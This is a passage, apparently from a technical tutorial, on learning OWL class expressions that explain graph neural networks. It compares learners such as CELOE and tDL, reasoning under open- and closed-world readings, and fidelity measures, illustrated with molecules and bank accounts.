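|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| hasStructure some Thing | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| hasAtom some Nitrogen | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| hasStructure some (Nitrogen_dioxide or Phenanthrene) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (hasAtom some Nitrogen) and (hasStructure only (not Methyl)) | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 |

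To reach the five-symbol expression, CELOE must first refine "hasStructure some Thing", which is no more accurate than Thing itself. If we ignore the tiny penalty for m, the CELOE score of "hasStructure some Thing" is 0.6 − 0.1 · (n − 1). The score of "hasAtom some Nitrogen" is 0.86 − 0.1 · (n − 1), because it gains 0.2 over its parent, "hasAtom some Thing". This lead of 0.26 is smaller than the penalty of 0.3 for three units of length, so CELOE extends the nitrogen expression by at most three more symbols before it returns to "hasStructure some Thing".

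With OCEL's weights, the nitrogen expression leads by 0.3 and each unit of length lowers the score by 0.02, so it can grow fifteen symbols longer than the alternatives before the penalty cancels its lead. OCEL can therefore reach the eight-symbol expression, which fits perfectly, and stop without trying the five-symbol one. CELOE's larger length penalty makes it return to short alternatives sooner, but it also means that CELOE may run out of time before it reaches the right expression if the network follows a complicated rule.

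Checking which individuals each candidate class expression covers takes most of the running time. Lehmann and Völker report that estimating coverage from a sample of individuals saved up to 99% of these checks and made the algorithm up to 30 times faster. Over 380 learning problems on seven ontologies, the results differed by about 0.2%.

### Noise and the stopping rule

"Has some nitrogen dioxide" and "has some nitrogen atom" both classify eight of the ten molecules correctly, but the nitrogen atom expression is more useful to a downward search. Adding a clause to it can exclude molecules 7 and 8, whereas no refinement of the nitrogen dioxide expression can bring back molecules 5 and 6. Lehmann and Hitzler's algorithm accounts for this difference with a setting called noise. If an expression misses more positives than the noise level times the total number of examples, it is "too weak",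 and the algorithm never expands it. The nitrogen dioxide expression misses two positives, so it is too weak at 0% noise but not at 20%, where the limit is two.

CELOE's default noise level is 0%. On the ten molecules, a default run can list "hasAtom some Nitrogen" among its results but discards "hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide", although the two expressions are equally accurate and the second covers two thirds of the positives and no negatives. A user has to raise the noise level to see such partial explanations.

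The term "noise level" comes from ordinary learning problems, in which some labels are wrong. When the task is to explain a network, no label is wrong in this sense, because the expression should describe whatever the network outputs. The noise level is then how much disagreement with the network the user will accept in return for a shorter expression.

OCEL stops as soon as it finds an expression whose accuracy is at least 1 minus the noise level. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that if a perfect ALC expression exists, the algorithm will find one, though the proof gives no useful limit on the time. According to the source code of DL-Learner, CELOE by default runs until it reaches a time limit or, if the user sets one, a limit on the number of expressions tested, even if it has already reached the noise level or found a perfect expression. It then returns the ten most accurate expressions it has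 found, with shorter ones first when accuracies are equal. If CELOE finds both perfect expressions for the ten molecules, it therefore ranks the five-symbol one higher.

Lehmann and Hitzler measured the price of length on 337 chemical compounds, some of which cause cancer. They ran OCEL at different noise levels and tested the results by tenfold cross-validation, in which the learner trains on nine tenths of the examples and the remaining tenth serves as the test, ten times over:

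| Noise level | Accuracy on held-out compounds | Average length | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62.9% | 4.9 | 0.6 seconds |
| 36% | 65.9% | 7.9 | 7 seconds |
| 32% | 67.4% | 10.7 | 160 seconds |
| 28% | 66.5% | 29.6 | 3,158 seconds |

Going from 32% to 28% made the expressions almost three times as long and the search twenty times as long, without improving accuracy on held-out compounds. Accuracy on the training compounds kept rising, which is a sign of overfitting. The labels came from cancer research, not from a network, so there may have been no smooth rule to find. A network does compute a definite function, but a long expression can still overfit the network's labels if the ontology lacks the right terms.

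### Breaking ties

Whether nitrogen dioxide or nitrogen makes the better short explanation depends on how one counts errors. Four common measures give these results for the ten molecules:

| Measure | Nitrogen dioxide | Nitrogen atom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Information gain | 0.42 bits | 0.32 bits |

The F1 score is TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP is the number of positives covered, FP the number of negatives covered and FN the number of positives missed. It does not count negatives correctly left out, which favours the broader expression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives covered and the share of negatives left out. Missing two of six positives lowers balanced accuracy less than covering two of four negatives does. Information gain measures how much knowing whether the expression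 covers a molecule reduces uncertainty about the molecule's label.

Two learners that work correctly can return different explanations of the same network just because they optimise different measures. Anyone who publishes such an explanation should report the measure along with the expression.

### Other learners

EvoLearner replaces the search tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and selects class expressions over many rounds. It generates the initial expressions from random walks through the graph, so they describe patterns that occur there. The search can move toward more general expressions as well as more specific ones, so a later round can recover positive examples that an earlier expression missed.

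Neural synthesis avoids the search. NCES trains a neural network on many learning problems with known solutions, and the network then translates a set of positive and negative examples directly into a class expression. This approach is fast on new problems, but such systems do poorly when a problem has only a few examples, because their training problems had many. Drill still searches with the refinement operator, but uses a neural network to choose which node to expand.

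The tree-based learner tDL comes from Demir, Yekini and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Based OWL Class Expression Learner over Large Graphs*. It works in four steps:

1. It collects the facts that directly involve each example.
2. It turns these facts into simple class expressions, such as "hasStructure some Methyl", and records for each example which of them hold.
3. It fits an ordinary decision tree to this table of yes-or-no features.
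4. It joins the conditions on each path to a positive leaf with "and", and then joins the paths with "or".

On the ten molecules, a tree that splits by information gain asks about nitrogen dioxide at the top. For the six molecules without it, the tree asks about phenanthrene, and every leaf is then pure. The resulting expression is

(hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide) or ((not (hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide)) and (hasStructure some Phenanthrene))

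It covers the same molecules as the five-symbol expression but has twelve symbols, because the path to the phenanthrene leaf includes the failed test for nitrogen dioxide. Larger trees can add more of these redundant tests. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that tDL's expressions can become much longer than those of other learners, and they use a language model to translate them into English. The model's three translations for the "aunt" problem differ in meaning, so this step can add errors.

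Demir and colleagues compared tDL with the other learners on two chemical data sets, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The table gives the F1 score on the examples used for learning ("fitted") and the average over tenfold cross-validation ("held out"):

| Learner | Mutagenesis, fitted | Mutagenesis, held out | Carcinogenesis, fitted | Carcinogenesis, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELOE | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
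| EvoLearner | 0.980 | 0.742 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Drill | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| NCES | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| tDL | 0.919 | 0.855 | 0.973 | 0.747 |

On carcinogenesis, tDL fits the examples almost perfectly but loses most of its advantage on held-out compounds. On mutagenesis, CELOE has the best held-out score, which is no lower than its score on the examples it was fitted to, as expected from a learner biased toward short expressions. The scores near 0.70 may mean very little, because an expression that covers every example has an F1 score of 0.67 if half of the examples are positive and 0.70 if 54% are.

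EvoLearner's figures may be too low. It averaged 0.817 on 18 problems about family relationships, but solved all 18 perfectly once Demir and colleagues reloaded the data before each problem. They report this correction only for the family problems.

On DBpedia, a graph of 1.15 billion facts extracted from Wikipedia, tDL returned perfect expressions for three learning problems in 62 to 71 seconds, while OCEL, CELOE, EvoLearner and Drill ran out of memory. But each problem had only one to three positive examples and a single negative one. One problem, for example, was to distinguish Barack Obama from Angela Merkel, which almost any fact about Obama does. The test therefore shows that tDL can handle a graph of this size, but gives no evidence about the quality of the expressions tDL learns.

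These comparisons all use benchmark labels, whereas the EDGE comparison ran CELOE and EvoLearner on the predictions of graph neural networks. A network's predictions may be easier to learn than benchmark labels, because a fixed function produces them, or harder, if that function relies on sums that the logic cannot express.

Most of these learners are now available in one Python library, Ontolearn. Its overview lists tDL, Drill, EvoLearner, CELOE, a limited version of OCEL, and CLIP, which narrows the search by predicting the length of the solution. It also lists NCES and two successors: NCES2, for a logic that includes counting and data values, and ROCES, which uses repeated sampling to handle different numbers of examples. Having them in one library makes it easy to try several on the same network, which helps identify the cause of a low score. If CELOE agrees poorly with the network but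 tDL does much better on held-out graphs, the ontology has the necessary terms, and the problem is CELOE's search or its preference for short expressions. If every learner does poorly, the ontology or the logic is the more likely cause.

### One expression or a pool

A single expression labels every graph, so one can measure its agreement with the network directly. But it also has to cover every pattern that might lead the network to assign a label, which makes it long. One of the more complex expressions that Lehmann and Hitzler learned for carcinogenesis excludes four types of atom and requires either three halide structures or both a positive laboratory test and five bonds of certain types.

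Himmelhuber and colleagues instead kept all the expressions from DL-Learner with an accuracy above 50%, which left 14 for "mutagenic" and 12 for "non-mutagenic". For each molecule, they present the expressions that cover it. Each expression is short, and a molecule with two suspicious features gets two explanations.

The 50% threshold is very low, because half of the molecules in their data belonged to each class. Ten of the mutagenic expressions, learned from the complete molecules, averaged only 56% accuracy. One expression in the pool, "hasAtom some Carbon", covers every molecule, so it cannot explain why the network labels some mutagenic and others not. Another, "hasAtom some Phosphorus", from the non-mutagenic pool, covers only 4% of the molecules. Since it misses nearly all the positives, which are half of the examples, it would pass Lehmann and Hitzler's test for weak expressions only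 at a noise level close to 50%.

A pool also needs a rule for combining its expressions into one label. For the ten molecules, the two tied expressions together score 8 out of 10 under either of two rules. If the student predicts "mutagenic" when at least one expression applies, it makes the same errors as "has some nitrogen atom", because every molecule with nitrogen dioxide contains nitrogen. If it requires both, it makes the same errors as "has some nitrogen dioxide". Replacing the nitrogen expression with "hasStructure some Phenanthrene", which is only 60% accurate by itself, gives a perfect pool under the first rule. Picking the most accurate expressions one by one would miss this combination.

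ParCEL looks for such combinations. As *Symmetric Parallel Class Expression Learning* explains, CELOE refines one general expression, while ParCEL collects partial solutions that each correctly describe some of the data, and joins them. ParCEL would keep nitrogen dioxide and phenanthrene and reject the nitrogen atom because it covers two negatives. This suits networks that assign the same label for several separate reasons.

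Comparing the highest-scoring expressions is useful even to a user who wants only one. "Nitrogen dioxide or phenanthrene" and "nitrogen but no methyl" both fit all ten molecules, but they give different results for any molecule that has both nitrogen dioxide and a methyl group. Running the network on such a molecule immediately gives evidence against one of the two expressions. Köhler and Heindorf use the network during the search itself, to score graphs generated from each candidate.

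### When one class is rare

Accuracy is a poor guide for the search when the network puts few individuals in the class. Suppose the network flags 5 of 100 bank accounts as fraudulent. OWL's empty class, Nothing, covers no accounts, so it agrees with the network on the other 95 and has an accuracy of 95%. An expression that covers all five flagged accounts and six others makes six errors, so its accuracy is 94%. With the noise level at 5%, Nothing counts as a solution under Lehmann and Hitzler's definition.

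In the harder of two poker problems, Lehmann and Hitzler's refinement search found an eleven-symbol definition that classified every test hand correctly. Two genetic-programming learners each returned a single symbol with 92.7% accuracy, presumably because one label was far more common than the other.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, giving Nothing a score of 0.5 and the expression with six errors a score of 0.97. DL-Learner offers a weighted accuracy that lets users set separate weights for positives and negatives or have the program balance them, but balancing is off by default. The F1 score also avoids the problem by giving Nothing a zero, although it is high for expressions that cover everything when most examples are positive.

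Another remedy is to learn from equal numbers of positives and negatives, as Himmelhuber and colleagues did, but the scores then apply only to that mixture. On a balanced sample, the expression for flagged accounts would agree with the network about 97% of the time. It covers eleven of the full 100 accounts, but the network flagged only five of those. Researchers who balance the examples for learning should still measure agreement on the natural mixture.

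### Keeping graphs for the test

Agreement with the network on the learning examples is a poor guide to agreement on new graphs. For tDL, it fell from 0.973 on the learning examples to 0.747 on new graphs. Himmelhuber and colleagues learned their expressions from 530 molecules and kept 800 others for testing. Test graphs are easier to obtain here than in ordinary machine learning because the network can label any graph without a laboratory test, so there is seldom a good reason to use a small test set.

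Choosing the settings also requires separate data. Lehmann and Hitzler used 30% of the cancer compounds to find the best noise level for OCEL, which scored 71.8% on them in cross-validation. With that noise level fixed, it scored 67.7% on the remaining compounds. Part of the difference may be chance, but the best score among many settings tends to overestimate performance. The same applies to the best of CELOE's ten expressions or the best of five learners, so a user who compares them needs one set of graphs for learning, another for choosing and a third for the final measurement.

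The final set should also exclude the graphs the network was trained on. The network may have memorised some of their labels, including labels that do not fit its general pattern, so agreement on these graphs could be higher or lower than on the graphs it will be used on.

For node classification, all the nodes may belong to one large graph, and removing the test nodes would change the neighbourhoods of the others. Leaving the test nodes out of the positive and negative examples is enough, and their facts can stay in the ontology. The learner must then not refer to individuals by name. By default, tDL builds features of the form "linked to this particular individual", and one of its expressions for "aunt" mentions a person called F5M66. In a network of payments, "pays account c1" might fit the flagged accounts perfectly without describing what kind of account c1 is. In the molecule ontology,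 where every atom belongs to a single molecule, a feature that names an atom can only help the learner memorise one example.

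## Checking which graphs a class expression covers

To compare a class expression with the network, a program must first find out which graphs the expression covers. It does this by instance checking, which tests whether the ontology entails that each individual belongs to the expression. For "some" and "and", the results are what a chemist would expect. For "not", "only" and counts, they depend on how the program treats facts that are missing from the ontology. Depending on that treatment, the same expression can agree with the network on every graph or on fewer than half.

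### One entailment and its justification

One of the expressions that Himmelhuber and colleagues learned for mutagenic molecules is "hasStructure some Ring_Size_5". They add it to the ontology under a name of its own, here Class_8. That the molecule graph_1 belongs to Class_8 then follows from four axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| hasStructure(graph_1, structure_1_1_1) | The molecule has a certain structure | Translation of the graph |
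| Hetero_aromatic_5_ring(structure_1_1_1) | This structure is a hetero-aromatic ring of size 5 | Translation of the graph |
| Hetero_aromatic_5_ring ⊑ Ring_Size_5 | Such rings are rings of size 5 | Chemical ontology |
| Class_8 ≡ hasStructure some Ring_Size_5 | Class_8 contains everything that has some ring of size 5 | Learner |

Reasoners such as Pellet and HermiT prove an entailment by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. To prove that graph_1 is in Class_8, they assume that it is not. By the definition of Class_8, none of graph_1's structures is then a ring of size 5. But one of them, structure_1_1_1, is a hetero-aromatic ring of size 5 and therefore a ring of size 5, which contradicts the assumption. If no contradiction follows, the individual can be outside the class without violating the ontology, so the ontology does not entail membership.

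The four axioms form a justification, which is a set of axioms that entails a statement but has no proper subset that does. The fact Compound(graph_1) is not part of the justification, because the conclusion follows without it.

A simple way to find a justification is to remove the ontology's axioms one at a time, putting an axiom back only if the entailment fails without it. One pass is enough, because an axiom that had to be put back is still needed after others are removed. However, this takes one call to the reasoner per axiom, and the mutagenesis ontology used in *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, 2026) has 82 general axioms and 47,722 facts. Programs therefore usually start with the axioms that share names with the statement, add more until the entailment holds, and prune only this smaller set. Some reasoners instead record the axioms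 they use during the proof.

An entailment can have several justifications, and sometimes many. If graph_1 had a second ring of size 5, the facts about that ring would prove the same conclusion. If a molecule has six methyl groups, each of the 15 pairs of groups gives a separate justification for "hasStructure min 2 Methyl". To find further justifications, a program deletes one axiom of a known justification from the ontology and searches the remaining axioms for another. It repeats this for every axiom of every justification it finds.

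For each entailment, Himmelhuber and colleagues keep only the justification with the fewest axioms. This rule doesn't break ties, so if a graph has two similar rings, either could end up in the explanation, and GNNExplainer may have marked the edges of only one of them.

Their justifications are short. All have at least three axioms, 20% of the expressions have justifications with four, and 8% have ones with five. A three-axiom justification contains little more than the fact that the molecule has, say, a methyl group. Himmelhuber and colleagues write that justifications add causal information from expert knowledge, but a justification only explains why the expression covers the molecule. The proof doesn't involve the network, so the four axioms about graph_1 would prove the same conclusion even if the network had labelled the molecule non-mutagenic.

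### What an OWL ontology leaves open

An entailment has to hold in every situation the ontology allows, and an OWL ontology allows situations that contain more than it lists. This is the open-world reading, under which a missing fact is unknown. Nitromethane, a molecule with seven atoms, shows the effect. Its translation lists one carbon (c1), three hydrogens (h1 to h3), one nitrogen (n1) and two oxygens (o1 and o2), each linked to the molecule by hasAtom. All the expressions below are true of nitromethane, but these facts entail only the first:

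| Expression | Entailed? | What the facts leave open | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| hasAtom some Nitrogen | Yes | – | – |
| hasAtom min 2 Oxygen | No | o1 and o2 may be two names for one atom | Distinctness |
| hasAtom only (Carbon or Hydrogen or Nitrogen or Oxygen) | No | An unlisted atom may be chlorine | Closure |
| not (hasAtom some Phosphorus) | No | An unlisted atom may be phosphorus, or a listed one may be phosphorus as well as carbon | Closure and disjointness |
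| hasAtom max 2 Oxygen | No | An unlisted atom may be oxygen, or c1 may be oxygen as well as carbon | Closure and disjointness |

The facts don't entail "hasAtom some Phosphorus" either, so the question of phosphorus stays undecided.

"Min 2" fails because OWL allows two names for the same thing, so o1 and o2 could be one individual. This often surprises people used to databases, but it is sensible on the web, where two sites may describe one person under different identifiers. "Min 2" follows once a distinctness axiom makes o1 and o2 different individuals.

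A closure axiom states that the molecule has no atoms other than those listed. In OWL, it is written "hasAtom only {c1, h1, h2, h3, n1, o1, o2}", where the braces list individuals. Disjointness axioms state that nothing belongs to two elements. With all three kinds of axiom, the ontology entails every expression in the table. The program that translates the graph can generate the closure and distinctness axioms because it has the complete list of atoms.

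But closure makes justifications longer. Proving that nitromethane contains nitrogen takes two axioms, one stating that n1 is one of its atoms and one stating that n1 is a nitrogen. Proving the "only" expression takes eight, the closure axiom and one axiom for the element of each of the seven atoms, and larger molecules need more. EL has no "only", so reasoners built for EL cannot use these closure axioms.

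### Programs that read missing facts as false

Under the closed-world reading, a fact missing from the data counts as false. Many class expression learners use some version of this reading. DL-Learner's *One page introduction* describes the fast instance checker, which runs Pellet once at the start, stores the results and can apply closed-world reasoning for later queries.

In Lehmann's source code, the program first uses an ordinary OWL reasoner to find the members of every named class and the pairs in every role, and stores them. The general axioms apply as usual at this stage, so structure_1_1_1 goes into the stored set for Ring_Size_5. The program then evaluates expressions on the stored sets from the inside out, as we did with the bank accounts. By default, every individual outside a class counts as a member of "not" that class, and different names count as different individuals. All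 five nitromethane expressions should therefore evaluate to true without extra axioms.

A comment in the code describes the method as "neither correct nor complete, but sufficient in many cases". For example, suppose every atom is a metal or a non-metal under a general axiom, and the facts list a7 only as an atom. The ontology then entails that a7 belongs to "Metal or Nonmetal". The fast checker finds a7 in neither stored set, so it excludes a7 from this class and includes it in "not (Metal or Nonmetal)", which contradicts the ontology. Such cases should be rare with translated graphs, because the facts include every atom's element.

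According to the documentation inside the code, "only" has its standard meaning by default, so an individual with no partners satisfies "r only C". But the code sets a different default, which also requires at least one partner in C. With this default, "pays only Criminal" doesn't cover the bank accounts p2 and c1, because they pay nobody. The expression "not (pays some (not Criminal))", which is normally equivalent, does cover them.

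The code that checks counts contains an error. To check "at least n" for a single individual, the program goes through its partners in order of their names. When it meets a partner outside the class, it returns false if fewer than n partners remain, ignoring those it has already counted. Suppose the names of nitromethane's atoms put them in the order hydrogen, hydrogen, hydrogen, carbon, oxygen, nitrogen, oxygen. At the nitrogen, the program has counted one oxygen and has only one atom left, so it wrongly rejects "hasAtom min 2 Oxygen". The check for "at most n" has a matching error. Anyone who publishes an expression with counts from this version should recompute its coverage independently.

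Ontolearn's *fast instance checker* also treats non-members as negative by default, and its results may be incomplete, according to its documentation. To save time, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues store the results of earlier checks. They compute "not C" as all individuals outside the stored set for C. An ordinary reasoner would return only the individuals that provably lie outside C, so adding this cache to it can change its answers.

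### The reading that fits a graph neural network

A graph neural network treats its input graph as complete. A zero in the adjacency matrix means that two atoms share no bond, and a sum over neighbours includes only the listed ones. The network has no value for "unknown" unless a designer adds one. In the theorems that match networks with class expressions, each expression is also evaluated in the graph exactly as given. The closed-world reading is therefore right for facts that come from the input graph.

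Another argument against the open-world reading is that adding a fact to an ontology never removes an entailment. Without closure axioms, adding an atom or a bond therefore never takes a graph out of the set that an expression covers. But ordinary networks have negative weights, so an extra atom can change their output from "yes" to "no". Without closure axioms, an expression under the open-world reading cannot reproduce such a change, even if its language includes "not".

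The ten molecules from the previous section show what this does to a fidelity score. The network labels six of them mutagenic, and two expressions fit all ten labels under the closed-world reading:

| Expression | Agreement, closed world | Agreement, open world |
|---|---|---|
| hasStructure some (Nitrogen_dioxide or Phenanthrene) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| (hasAtom some Nitrogen) and (hasStructure only (not Methyl)) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

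Without closure axioms, no reasoner can prove that a molecule lacks an unlisted methyl group. The second expression then covers nothing, so it agrees with the network only on the four non-mutagenic molecules. The same expression scores 100% or 40% on the same network, depending on a setting that papers may not mention. The risk of such a discrepancy is greatest when one program learns the expressions and another tests them. Himmelhuber and colleagues define entailment by what a standard OWL reasoner can derive, but the expressions they print contain no "not", "only" or upper limits, so the setting makes little difference to their results.

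A closed-world statement describes the input graph, which may differ from the real object. For example, some molecular data sets leave out hydrogen atoms. "Not (hasAtom some Hydrogen)" is then true of every input graph even though most of the molecules contain hydrogen, so a chemist who reads it as a statement about the molecules will be misled.

Facts from other sources may need the open-world reading. For example, if an ontology lists laboratory test results, a missing result may mean that nobody ran the test. A careful set-up closes the roles that come from the graph and leaves such facts open.

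### Background facts the network never received

The justification for graph_1 uses the axiom that hetero-aromatic rings of size 5 are rings of size 5, which the network never had. This axiom is harmless because it adds only what one could already work out from the molecule's atoms and bonds.

Other background knowledge does add information. Suppose an ontology of bank accounts records the country where each account is registered and contains an axiom that accounts from certain countries are high-risk. The expression "HighRiskAccount" might agree with a network's fraud labels in 95% of cases because these accounts tend to make unusual payments. If the network received only the payments, it cannot have used the country, so the expression predicts the network's output without describing what it computes. The same problem can arise with one of the carcinogenesis expressions in the previous section,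 which mentions a positive laboratory test that a network trained on atoms and bonds does not receive as input.

Justifications help to detect this if the program records where each axiom came from, because a user can then see whether a proof relies on a fact from outside the graph. One justification may not be enough, since another might prove the same conclusion from the graph alone. A more direct test is to delete all outside facts about individuals and repeat the instance checks. If the coverage changes, the student relies on information that the teacher lacked.

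An error in the general axioms, such as a wrong subclass axiom, can also change the coverage result for every graph that contains the structure the axiom concerns. The student's agreement with the network may then fall even though the learner and the network both work as intended.

### The cost of checking

The cost of an instance check depends on the logic. Complexity theory gives the growth of the running time in the worst case, as the ontology and the expression get larger:

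| Logic of the ontology and expression | Worst-case time | Complexity class | Typical reasoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | Polynomial | PTime-complete | ELK |
| ALC and ALCQ | Exponential | ExpTime-complete | HermiT, Pellet, Openllet, JFact |
| OWL 2 DL, the full language | Doubly exponential | N2ExpTime-complete | HermiT, Pellet, Openllet, JFact |

These limits apply to the hardest ontologies, and chemical ontologies with a simple class hierarchy are usually much easier to reason over. The closed-world reading takes less computation because the program considers a single situation and evaluates each part of the expression once for each individual. This takes polynomial time in EL, ALC and ALCQ. The program still needs an ordinary reasoner for the first pass.

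The number of checks can be a larger burden than any single check. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues tested 1,572 expressions on the mutagenesis ontology, which has 14,145 individuals, so checking every pair would take about 22 million checks. When C is a subclass of D, they check only the individuals already found in D, because no others can belong to C. This rule suits a downward search, in which each refinement is a subclass of its parent. On the carcinogenesis data, a cache based on this rule cut the average running time of the learner OCEL from over 100 seconds to under 20. EvoLearner gained nothing, because it evaluates most candidates only once.

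Of the four symbolic reasoners tested, HermiT was the slowest and Openllet the fastest. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues left out ELK, which handles only an extension of EL.

### Whether people can follow the result

A correct entailment helps users only if they can work out what the expression covers. Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, using class expressions that describe which questions a question-answering system gets right. ChatGPT translated two expressions into English. The 41 participants, recruited among computer scientists, predicted whether the system would answer each of 20 questions correctly. For each question, they received the translation and enough facts to apply it. Some participants answered only part of the survey. The majority was right on 16 of the 20 questions.

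This is encouraging, since the expressions had 20 and 24 symbols, far more than "hasStructure some Ring_Size_5". But Zhang and colleagues used only questions on which the expression gave the right prediction. The study therefore measures how well people apply an expression, not how well they would predict the system in practice, where these two expressions had F1 scores of only 0.56 and 0.57.

Two translation errors caused the four failures. ChatGPT turned the role "manifestation of" into "something that has a type or form", so participants ignored the relevant facts. It also treated "not agent" as "not a person", which is not how the ontology defines the class. Showing the original expression next to the translation would at least let an expert notice such errors.

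Proofs seem to be harder to follow. In *Applying a Model of Text Comprehension to Automated Verbalizations of EL Derivations*, Perleth, Schiller and Glimm gave 17 people English versions of five- to seven-step proofs from a medical ontology, some with a deliberate error, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. The participants were right in 31 of the 47 judgements that counted, or 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ordering the sentences so that each connected to earlier text made no clear difference. The sample is small, and more than half of those who started the survey gave up.

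Perleth and colleagues also describe an earlier model that estimates how many people can follow a proof by multiplying the shares who can follow each step. If 90% of people can follow each step, 81% can follow two steps and about 53% can follow six. Its developers tested it only on two-step proofs, but it suggests that the ring proof should be much easier to follow than a long proof that something is absent.

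### The entailment rate

The entailment rate of an expression is the share of the checked individuals that it provably covers. Himmelhuber and colleagues, who call it the entailment frequency, found rates from 4% to 100% on their molecules. The rate measures how general an expression is, and it limits how well the expression can agree with the network. Let r be the entailment rate and p the share of graphs that the network puts in the class. Then

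|p + r − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − r|

If the network puts half of the graphs in the class, an expression that covers every graph agrees with it on 50% of them. An expression that covers only 4% of the graphs agrees on 54% if the network puts all of the covered graphs in the class, and on 46% if it puts none of them there. Overall agreement therefore gives almost no information about a rare expression. A better measure is the share of the covered graphs that the network puts in the class. If this share is close to 100%, the expression may be a useful partial explanation, for example as one of a pool of expressions.

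A high rate is not a problem if the network puts nearly all graphs in the class. Computing the rate separately for each predicted class shows whether an expression separates the classes. Among the ten molecules, "hasAtom some Nitrogen" covers 100% of those the network labels mutagenic and 50% of the others.

Extreme rates can also point to a technical fault. If an expression with "not", "only" or "max" has a rate of exactly 0%, the reasoner may be using the open-world reading without closure axioms. If every expression has a rate of 100%, even "Nothing", the ontology probably contains a contradiction. For example, with disjointness axioms in place, listing one atom as both carbon and oxygen creates a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a standard reasoner will either stop with an error or report that every expression covers every graph.

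## Measuring how often the student agrees with the network

Once a program has found which graphs a class expression covers, comparing the expression with the network is a matter of counting. Output fidelity is the share of held-out cases on which the student and the teacher give the same label:

fidelity = (number of held-out cases x with S(x) = T(x)) / N

Here S(x) is the student's label, which is "yes" if the expression covers x, T(x) is the network's label, and N is the number of held-out cases. The formula does not use the true labels, unlike ground-truth accuracy, which is the share of cases on which S(x) equals the true label.

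The word "fidelity" has other meanings in this field. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), one fidelity score measures how close the network's output on the important subgraphs is to its output on the whole graph, which doesn't involve a student. The 2021 mutagenicity study uses the word to mean mask overlap. Fidelity scores from different papers therefore often can't be compared.

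### High fidelity with low accuracy, and the reverse

BAMultiShapes is a data set of random graphs with small shapes attached: houses, wheels and grids. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three kinds of shape. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, trained a type of network called GraphSAGE on these graphs. It reached an accuracy of only 47.5%, but the rules they extracted from it had a fidelity of 100%. The table sets these rules beside the true rule, and adds the ten molecules from earlier sections, supposing again that laboratory tests found molecules 5 and 6 harmless:

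| Teacher | Student | Fidelity | Ground-truth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE on BAMultiShapes | The extracted rules | 100% | 47.5% |
| GraphSAGE on BAMultiShapes | The true rule | 47.5% | 100% |
| Network for the ten molecules | Nitrogen dioxide or phenanthrene | 100% | 80% |
| Network for the ten molecules | Nitrogen dioxide | 80% | 100% |

The students in the first and third rows explain the network better because they reproduce its mistakes. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, in which the network misclassified every training graph that contained all three shapes. The formula extracted from the network also puts these graphs in class 1, which reveals the mistake.

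The 100% fidelity in the first row may have been easy to reach. That network and one of another design, GAT, both had an accuracy of exactly 47.5% on BAMultiShapes, and the rules for both had a fidelity of 100%. Both networks probably put every graph in the same class, so a rule that always gives that class would match them perfectly.

### Agreement beyond chance

A fidelity score needs a comparison with what a student could achieve without learning anything. Take the network from the section on learning that flags 5 of 100 bank accounts as fraudulent, and the expression that covers those five accounts and six others. OWL's classes Nothing and Thing, which cover no accounts and all accounts, serve as the uninformed students:

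| Student | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Thing | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 0 |
| The learned expression | 94% | 45% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of the student's "yes" cases that the network also labels "yes", here 5 of 11. Recall is the share of the network's "yes" cases that the student also labels "yes", here all five. F1 combines the two. All three use the network's label as the reference, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses the true label.

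Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance. Let A be the fidelity, p the share of cases that the network labels "yes", and q the share that the student labels "yes". If the student handed out its "yes" labels at random, the two would be expected to agree on a share E of the cases:

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For the learned expression, p is 0.05 and q is 0.11, so E is 0.851 and κ is (0.94 − 0.851) / 0.149, or about 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the network puts every case in one class and the student does the same, E is 1 and kappa is undefined, which is right because nobody can tell from such a test whether the student has learned anything.

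### How many test cases are enough

A fidelity score A measured on a sample also has a sampling error. For N independent test cases, the usual 95% margin is about ±1.96 · √(A(1 − A)/N). At 90% fidelity, 100 cases give a margin of about six percentage points, and a margin of one point requires about 3,500 cases.

This formula fails when the student agrees with the network on every test case, because it then gives a margin of zero. We can instead bound the rate of disagreement directly. If the true rate is d, the probability of seeing no disagreement in N cases is (1 − d)^N. This falls below 5% once d exceeds roughly 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the student agrees with the network on all of 800 held-out molecules, we can therefore be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than about 0.4% of such molecules. With only ten molecules, the exact upper limit is 26%.

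Both calculations apply only to new cases from the same source as the test cases. They don't show how often the student agrees with the network on unusual molecules that the source rarely supplies, or whether the two assign labels on the same basis.

### The EDGE study

Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, measured the fidelity of class expressions to graph neural networks on three data sets and compared it with scores for explanations made of subgraphs. The task was node classification, so each person, molecule or rock unit is a node in one large graph:

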